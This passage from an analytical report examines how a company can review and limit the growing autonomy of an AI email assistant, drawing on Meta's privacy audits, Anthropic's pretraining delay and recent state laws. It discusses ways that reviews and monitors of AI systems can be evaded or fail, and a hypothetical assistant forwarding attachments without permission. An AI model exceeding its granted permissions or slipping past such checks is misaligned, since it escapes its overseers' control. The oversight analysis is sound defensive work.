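| Cap on total expected losses | 100 hours to keep the list of grants up to date, 15 to test each launch, 5 a month to test small changes, and 10 for each of four trades | 320 |
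| Expiry dates | 16 hours twice a year for each of the five grants that spend money, 1 hour a year for each of the other seven, and 16 to examine one of those seven in depth | 183 |
| Reversible launches | 10 hours to check each launch, 24 for a yearly drill on each of the five grants that spend money, and half an hour each quarter to test the product with each grant switched off | 224 |

All four remedies would take 1,127 hours, or about 70% of one full-time job. In practice they would take somewhat less, because all four can use the same list of grants. Engineers would also have to build the off switches and undo commands, which would add 320 hours at 40 hours a launch.

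At $100 an hour, the reviewers cost about $113,000 a year. If they reduce expected losses from $314,000 to $150,000, they save $164,000, which is more than they cost. If they reduce losses by only a third, they cost slightly more than they save. A product with ten times as many users would have roughly ten times the losses but need few extra reviewer hours, so these remedies suit large products best. Because the company pays the reviewers while its users bear most of the losses, a review can be worthwhile overall and still reduce profits.

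The work grows faster than the number of grants. If no grants end, the assistant will have 28 after two more years, and the number of pairs will rise from 66 to 378. To test the same share of them, reviewers would need about 275 hours per review for that step instead of 48.

### Writing more code than people can release

AI tools could help the company launch more often, which would give reviewers more work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The adopters made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) but only 30% more releases.

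The 180% combines the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Agents that work alone added only about 34% to commits. The 30% comes entirely from the other two kinds of tools, because the agents that work alone in the study couldn't publish releases themselves.

Demirer and colleagues think human work, such as reviewing code, limits how much of the extra code reaches users. Their results fit that explanation, but they inferred the bottleneck from public activity and didn't time any reviews. Autonomous agents raised the number of pull requests by about 72%, and someone normally has to check each one.

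For the email company, 30% more launches would mean about ten a year instead of eight. The cap and the reversibility checks take 25 hours per launch, so that part of the work would grow from 200 hours a year to 260. If launches grew as much as commits, to 2.8 times the current number, it would reach 560 hours. Each launch might also contain more code, with about 2.2 times as many commits per release (2.8 ÷ 1.3), although this is a rough figure for a typical product.

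Companies already spend a lot of time on code review. Bhati cites a Google finding that the average code change takes its author about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it. A launch with 100 changes would therefore require about 100 hours of this work, four times as long as the 25 hours of extra checks.

Slowing down for a review may also do less harm than managers fear. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from at most about 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps didn't rise. More launches don't automatically bring more value, though a feature in an established product may do better than a new app.

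### Privacy reviews that Meta could not skip

Meta has had to run reviews under orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC had accused the company, then called Facebook, of misleading users about who could see their information. A 2012 settlement required it to run a privacy programme and have an outside firm assess the programme every two years.

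The accounting firm PwC did the 2017 assessment, and the campaign group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". By then, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million users.

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains how assessors could miss such problems. Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, had both chosen a type of assessment that relies on management's own statements. An assessor could therefore certify a programme as reasonable because managers had said it was. Google's assessment covered seven vague points, such as whether the company had a written programme and employees working on it. Gray quotes a security expert who compares a similar certificate to clearing a high-jump bar that the company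 designed itself. The public versions of the assessments were heavily redacted, so the assessors may have done tests that Gray couldn't see.

A better review would test limits directly. In another of Gray's examples, one reviewer checks whether a company has a strong password policy, while a second tries to set a weak password. At the email company, the first would read that payments have a $500 limit, and the second would ask the assistant to pay $501.

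PwC's next assessment under the 2012 order ran to February 2019 and did find that Facebook had not effectively implemented the required safeguards, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. But by then the Cambridge Analytica scandal was already public. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

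The new order was stricter. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause* (May 2023), Meta must review every new or modified product before launch and assess privacy risks across the whole company every year, which is closer to a full review. Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), Meta must also record known safeguards that it chose not to use, and why. According to the legal news site JD Supra, assessors may no longer base their conclusions on management's assertions, and they meet a board committee without managers present.

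The consultancy Protiviti did the first assessment under these terms in 2021. It found the foundations in place but called for "substantial additional work". MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports that one problem was that independent standards and oversight were not yet fully established. Meta (2024) argued that the assessment had confirmed that its programme was effective and that it had already addressed the findings. Stricter terms may explain why Protiviti was more critical than PwC had been in 2017, but the assessor and the programme had changed too.

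In 2023 the FTC proposed to stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no material gaps. A law firm's article, *FTC attempts end run to ban Meta from monetizing minors' data* (2023), objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". The worry is reasonable because a gap in staff training could then hold up an unrelated feature. The email company could use a narrower rule, in which a gap in payment controls blocks only new payment features.

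### Meta's automated risk assessments

Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, or 21,600 a year. It would need about 68 full-time reviewers if each review took one person five hours, and about 338 if each took 25 hours. A company with that many reviews has a strong reason to automate them.

In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, and the product team would decide whether to ask for a human review.

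Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the internal documents showed it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Krieger saw room for some automation but warned that quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far, because earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking that missed significant risks.

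Random audits can estimate how often automated reviews miss serious risks, but they catch few of the individual mistakes. Suppose Meta automates 90% of its reviews and 1% of those 19,440 decisions miss a serious risk. An audit of 500 random decisions would find about five of the 194 mistakes. Meta could estimate its error rate, but most of the risky features would stay in use unless it could use those five mistakes to find the others.

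In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. According to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, an internal memo from Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, attributed the cuts to a move from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent, automated process.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes a system in which AI usually does a first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest cases. The AI can also scan code for problems as engineers write it and monitor products after launch. Protti argues that this finds risks earlier and applies standards more consistently. That is plausible, since tired reviewers are inconsistent and faults are easier to fix early, but Protti gives no figures for how many risks the AI misses or how often experts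 overrule it.

Automation helps Meta's reviews fit its release schedule, but it may also weaken the reviewers' power to stop a launch. eMarketer cites a February 2025 report in The Information that privacy teams might lose authority over decisions to delay products. If the product team also decides whether a person reviews its work, the people with the most to gain from a launch control how closely anyone examines it.

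### AI as a reviewer's assistant

AI is well suited to the tedious parts of a review. Arora and colleagues propose a written policy for each agent that lists what it may do alone, what it may only propose and what it may never do. It also specifies which tests to repeat when the underlying model changes. The email company could have an AI compare such a policy with the assistant's logs every night. If the assistant had started forwarding attachments without permission, someone would find out the next morning instead of at the next full review.

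Under the assumptions in the table, AI could save up to 164 of the 1,127 hours by listing the grants, keeping the list up to date and running the tests with each grant switched off. It would save far more if it also approved launches, but then the company would have to check the AI's judgment too. Bhati asks what independent evidence remains when one AI model writes a change and another approves it.

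Suppose the AI that writes the code leaves a serious flaw in 10% of launches, and the AI reviewer misses 10% of those flaws. If their errors are independent, 1% of launches go out with a serious flaw. If both are versions of the same model and miss the same things, the figure could be close to 10%. For risky changes, Bhati recommends combining different kinds of evidence, such as automated security scans, tests written by people and a trial release to a few users.

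The company can also test the AI reviewer by planting faults and counting how many it catches. If it catches all 30 faults in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence), and that limit applies only to faults like the planted ones. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the reviewing model. The AI should read logs and code directly, because a review based on a team's questionnaire depends on how honestly and carefully the team filled it in.

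### Comparing the four remedies

| Remedy | Reviewer hours a year | Data needed | Ease of evasion | Effect if people ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 400 | Old version, list of grants, logs and incidents | Easy: postpone the review or reset the baseline | Autonomy keeps growing |
| Cap on total expected losses | 320 | Loss estimates for the whole product | Moderate: underestimate losses or raise the ceiling | Losses pass the ceiling |
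| Expiry dates | 183 | End dates and evidence for renewal | Easy: renew without a real review | Grants end, and users approve each action again |
| Reversible launches | 224, plus engineers' time | Links between features, saved states and drill results | Moderate: test only the off switch | The means of withdrawal gradually stop working |

Expiry dates are the only remedy that reduces autonomy even if nobody acts, but the software has to enforce them. In 2018 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to a user's data if that person hadn't used them for 90 days. The FTC alleges that the company continued to share data with some of these apps until June 2020. Meta now requires outside developers to confirm once a year how and why they use each type of data, so regular renewals are possible even at a very large company.

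The email company should begin with reversible launches because reversibility is hard to add later and doesn't require managers to agree on how much risk is acceptable. From the first launch, it should give every grant an off switch and an entry in the list, and keep a working copy of the drafting version.

The first full review should follow after six months. The four grants in force then will form only six pairs, so reviewers could test them all in 24 hours. The review will also measure the total, which managers need before they can set a cap.

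Expiry dates become most useful in the fourth quarter, when the assistant first spends money by booking travel. A company should introduce them earlier if its managers would override a cap the first time it blocked a popular feature, because letting a grant lapse takes less determination than stopping a launch.

### The case for continuous monitoring

A company could monitor the product continuously instead of running periodic reviews. The best argument for this is that AI products change too quickly for periodic reviews. METR's November review of Anthropic's models, for example, appeared almost four months after the date it covered. Monitoring covers the current version and measures actual losses instead of estimating them. If it detects that more users are switching on automatic payments, the company can restrict the assistant the same day. Monitoring also doesn't delay launches, and nobody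 has to persuade a manager to pay for another review.

Software could adjust autonomy for each user. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built Hedwig, a coding agent that uses a developer's approvals and corrections to learn when to ask for permission. They tested it on two small tasks with 11 file changes, using a simulated cautious developer. An AI judge decided that four of the changes needed approval. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four. With a simulated permissive developer, the judge decided that no questions were needed, but Hedwig still asked four.

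This is a very small test, and learning from approvals has a serious weakness. Hedwig treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer questions, but a developer who has stopped reading the prompts can reach that rate too.

Monitoring can also use a moving baseline without anyone noticing. An alarm that goes off only when losses rise by 10% from one month to the next will miss growth of 3% a month, which makes losses 70% higher after eighteen months. The company can detect this growth by adding a second alarm that compares losses with the fixed baseline.

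Even then, monitoring won't find a dangerous combination of grants that no scammer has used yet, and it can't show whether the assistant's benefits justify its total losses. So the email company still needs full reviews for payments. Monitoring with both alarms would probably be enough for an assistant that only archives newsletters and sorts messages, because users can easily undo its mistakes.

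## Adopting reviews alone or requiring them of every company

A company that reviews its payment features carefully may launch them months after a rival that doesn't. Whether it can tolerate the delay depends on what the rival does and on whether customers care about the review.

### Two companies and one decision

Suppose the email company has one rival. Each must decide whether to do full reviews and act on the results, which sometimes means holding back a popular feature. If both review, each earns $10 million a year. If neither does, frauds make people wary of email assistants in general, and each earns $8 million. If only one reviews, it loses customers to the rival's extra features and earns $5 million, while the rival earns $12 million.

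If the rival reviews, the email company earns $10 million with reviews and $12 million without them. If the rival doesn't, the email company earns $5 million with reviews and $8 million without them. It earns more without reviews in both cases. The rival faces the same choice, so neither reviews and each earns $8 million, although each would earn $10 million if both reviewed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

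The result changes if customers will pay for a reviewed product. The table shows the email company's earnings in millions of dollars.

| Email company | Rival | Customers pay nothing extra | They pay $4 million more for any reviewed product | They pay $4 million more only if the other product has no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Reviews | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Doesn't review | Reviews | 12 | 12 | 12 |
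| Reviews | Doesn't review | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Doesn't review | Doesn't review | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If customers pay extra for any reviewed product, a company earns more by reviewing, whatever its rival does (14 against 12, or 9 against 8). Any premium above $3 million has this effect. With a premium between $2 million and $3 million, each company wants to review only if the other does, so the market could settle with both reviewing or with neither.

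The premium might also disappear once both companies review, because customers were paying for the difference. The email company would then want to review only if its rival didn't. The market would probably end up with one cautious assistant and one bold one, which may suit customers who understand the choice. That outcome wouldn't help people outside the market, such as a restaurant owner who loses money on the bold assistant's mistaken bookings.

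In the earlier estimate, the reviewers' time cost about $113,000 a year, a small part of the $3 million the email company loses by reviewing alone. Most of the loss comes from customers who leave when the company acts on what the reviews find. Losing 25,000 customers who each pay $120 a year would account for the full $3 million.

### Markets that reward a lone reviewer

Apps for individuals mostly resemble the version without a premium. Someone choosing between two assistants can quickly see which one pays bills, but not whether anybody reviewed its permission to do so. The assistant may also run for years before it receives a false invoice that tests that permission.

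Reviews are more likely to be profitable in business software. Banks and hospitals are responsible for what their suppliers' software does, and many large firms ask for an auditor's security report before they sign a contract. A supplier with a report can therefore make sales that it would otherwise lose. But a customer who only checks that the report exists rewards a shallow review as much as a deep one, and the privacy assessments that Gray examined show how shallow a formal assessment can be.

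Car buyers can reward safety because independent testers publish crash ratings that are easy to compare. Buyers of AI assistants would need something similar, such as the number of false payments per million, measured the same way for every product.

Responsible practices may also help AI developers recruit. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top", but the essay gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. The effect is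 probably weaker for everyday permissions, such as how an email assistant handles invoices, because few researchers choose an employer on that basis.

### Anthropic's training delay and waiting periods

The closest recent experience of one company holding back alone concerns training and using AI models, not permissions in a product. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter also mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", so the signatories believed their employers were in something like the prisoner's dilemma.

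OpenAI partly agreed. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it.

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic, without waiting for its rivals, had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

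As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait after it trains a model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). During the wait, the company won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency lengthen the period.

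Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates the effect of each measure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, once | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
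| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model, by law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

These figures come from a model of future AI progress and are very uncertain. Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. The figures differ because research continues during the training delay, so a 42-day pause postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 5% to 7% of its length, while a short wait that applies to every model adds up. Similarly, the email company should expect that postponing one launch by six weeks would change little if the other teams kept launching.

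The cost to Anthropic is hard to judge. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster, but one morning's trading can't show what it will cost.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter said Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety. A company that holds back alone needs some way to prove it, or it makes the sacrifice without earning customers' trust or persuading rivals to follow.

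The second commenter also explained why Anthropic might not want to stop completely. If it believes there is an 80% chance that things will go well when it leads and a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. But every developer can believe it is the careful one, and the competitor clauses in some companies' safety frameworks allow similar reasoning.

### What state laws require periodically

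California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

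The law does cover autonomy, in that its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that commits theft or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If each affected user of the email assistant lost $6,000, one fault would have to hit about 167,000 people to reach that figure. The assistant's expected losses could triple and still be far below it.

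New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

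None of these duties requires a company to list what its products may do without approval or to compare that list with a fixed baseline. An annual audit would be frequent enough for a full review, but auditors who check a developer against its own safety framework will examine payment permissions only if the framework covers them.

Most product companies fall outside these laws. The California and New York laws apply their main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If all of the email company's million users paid $120 a year, its revenue would be $120 million. It also probably buys its AI model from another company.

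A large developer could still use SB 53 to make a promise about product autonomy more credible. The law lets California fine a developer that doesn't follow its own published framework, so a developer whose framework promised a yearly review of all product permissions could be fined for skipping one. That risk also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the framework.

### Five routes to common rules

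Only a statute can bind a company that doesn't want to take part. In the two-company example, a $4 million fine for skipping reviews would work much like the premium. A company would earn $10 million by reviewing and $8 million by skipping if its rival reviewed, or $5 million by reviewing and $4 million by skipping if its rival didn't. Both companies would therefore review, and each would earn $10 million, more than they earned without the law.

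Legislation can take a long time, though. Amodei first called for a slowdown on September 12, 2026, and other AI leaders soon backed the idea. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks later there were no new laws. A federal law could also be weaker than the state laws it replaced, so Amodei wants any federal bill to set a minimum that states may exceed. Companies would then have to follow several sets of rules, which is manageable if the states at least count grants and losses in the same way.

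An industry standard could supply that common method. It might specify how to record a baseline, which permissions count as grants and how to test them together. Without a standard, a company could call almost any meeting a full review. But companies help write the standard and may choose tests that their products already pass.

Large customers can move faster than legislators. A bank could refuse to buy the email assistant unless the company reviews all its grants every year and shares the results with the bank. If the contract is worth more than $3 million a year to whichever company does the reviews, it changes the decision about whether to adopt them, even without a new law. The company may review the whole product for the bank, which would also protect its other customers. But it could instead switch off risky features only for the bank.

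Insurers could charge careful companies lower premiums. Suppose the email company reimburses its users and insures those payments at a premium 20% above expected losses. Reducing expected losses from $314,000 to $150,000 would save it about $197,000 a year in premiums, well over the $113,000 its reviewers cost. To offer that discount, the insurer needs reliable loss figures, and the most serious harms are too rare to provide many. The insurer also risks having all its customers claim at once if a scam fools every assistant in the same week.

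Companies can also publish an agreement and watch each other. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. Amodei notes that it advocated steps similar to Anthropic's earlier unilateral commitment to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. This is a point in favour of the Race to the Top, although the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's example led to the accord.

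Such an agreement can last if the companies expect to compete for years. Suppose each promises to review and will stop reviewing for good if it catches the other cheating. A company that cheats gains $2 million in the first year ($12 million instead of $10 million) and loses $2 million in every later year ($8 million instead of $10 million). Keeping the promise pays if the company values a dollar earned next year at 50 cents or more today. If cheating takes two years to discover, that threshold rises to about 71 cents. Published results and outside reviewers help companies discover cheating sooner, so they matter more than the wording of the promise.

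### Competition law

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, limits what rivals may agree among themselves. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. It quotes Amodei, who had written that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had replied that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

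The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). So even on their view of the law, the email company could review its grants alone or lobby for a statute. It could face legal risk if it agreed with its rival that both would conduct reviews.

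AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions have met suspicion. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes an attempt earlier in the year to include a narrow exemption in annual defence legislation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that request more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can be consistent, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome either one, but companies that wanted to keep out new competitors would also make both.

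For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition-law experts whether safety agreements between AI companies need special treatment. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states in advance whether the department would be likely to challenge a plan. One expert thought a standard-setting organisation could work under existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

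The experts also disagreed about whether safety can justify an agreement at all. One argued that the authorities shouldn't weigh harm to competition against benefits of another kind. That expert cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

The email company should therefore be careful about what it agrees to. If it and a rival promise each other not to offer automatic payments before 2028, they directly limit what customers can buy. An open standard for measuring false payments should be much easier to defend, because each company remains free to decide what to launch. The companies shouldn't exchange launch dates or prices while they write the standard.

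### Small firms, foreign rivals and poor measures

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies shape regulation to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but companies with many small custom models can't.

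The email example supports part of this. Reviewers who cost $113,000 a year add 11 cents per user at a company with a million users and $11.30 per user at a start-up with 10,000. The start-up's share of the $314,000 in expected losses would be $3,140, so a full set of reviews would cost 36 times as much as the harm it was meant to reduce.

A law could avoid this by exempting products that can't do much damage. If each user could lose at most $6,000, a threshold of $100 million in possible losses would cover payment assistants with more than about 16,700 users and exempt the start-up. Such a threshold is fairer than an exemption based on revenue alone, because a small company can sell a dangerous product. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates make a similar point about small models that people can download and customise.

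Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approval. In the two-company example, liability would have the same effect as the fine if skipping reviews raised a company's expected compensation payments by more than $3 million a year. It would also let each company find the cheapest way to reduce harm. But few people sue over a $5 loss, and a start-up can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company owns. Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability rules, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability isn't enough by itself.

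Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the company that is winning the race set its pace. The same worry applies to product rules. If the email company wrote them, it might define a safe payment feature as one that works like its own.

Foreign competition is a stronger objection to slowing AI research than to reviewing products. Amodei estimates that leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Without such an agreement, a country that wants safer email assistants can still require reviews of every assistant sold to its residents, just as it applies its car-safety rules to imported cars. Enforcement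 would be harder for software that people download from a foreign developer with no local office.

A law can also keep a bad measure in place after its flaws are known. If legislators capped the number of grants, companies would bundle several permissions into each grant, and the cap would remain until legislators amended the statute. One of the Chamber's experts raised this problem about exemptions, arguing that technology could make the rules obsolete and that agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law.

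Even people who want to slow AI development disagree about what to regulate. Amodei proposes blocking models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, while Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. How to measure product autonomy is at least as unsettled, so a law could require companies to record a fixed baseline, compare the whole product with it every year and publish their method. An agency could set the exact measure, which would expire after three years unless renewed on new evidence.

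### What a company can do without its rivals

The email company can start with measures its users will hardly notice. It can keep a list of all grants, save a working copy of the drafting version, and make access keys expire with the permissions they serve. Keeping the list and regularly testing the product with each grant switched off would cost about $16,400 a year by the earlier estimates, and the company would not lose customers to a rival by doing so.

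Letting unused permissions expire also disrupts little work, because nobody was using them. Off switches take more engineering time, but the company can also use them when an ordinary fault occurs.

Two full reviews a year would cost about $40,000, so the company can afford to measure its AI's total autonomy even if no other company does the same. But a written record of known risks could help someone who later sues the company. A law requiring every company to keep such records would at least stop a company from gaining an advantage by staying ignorant of its risks.

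A strict cap is much harder to adopt alone, because it may block a feature that a rival already sells. Withdrawing a popular permission alone is also much harder, for the reasons that make autonomy hard to take back. The company could still do either where customers pay for caution, or where one fraud would cost it more than losing the customers who might leave. Otherwise, it could use its own review as evidence for a common rule and publicly commit to following that rule as soon as its competitors have to.
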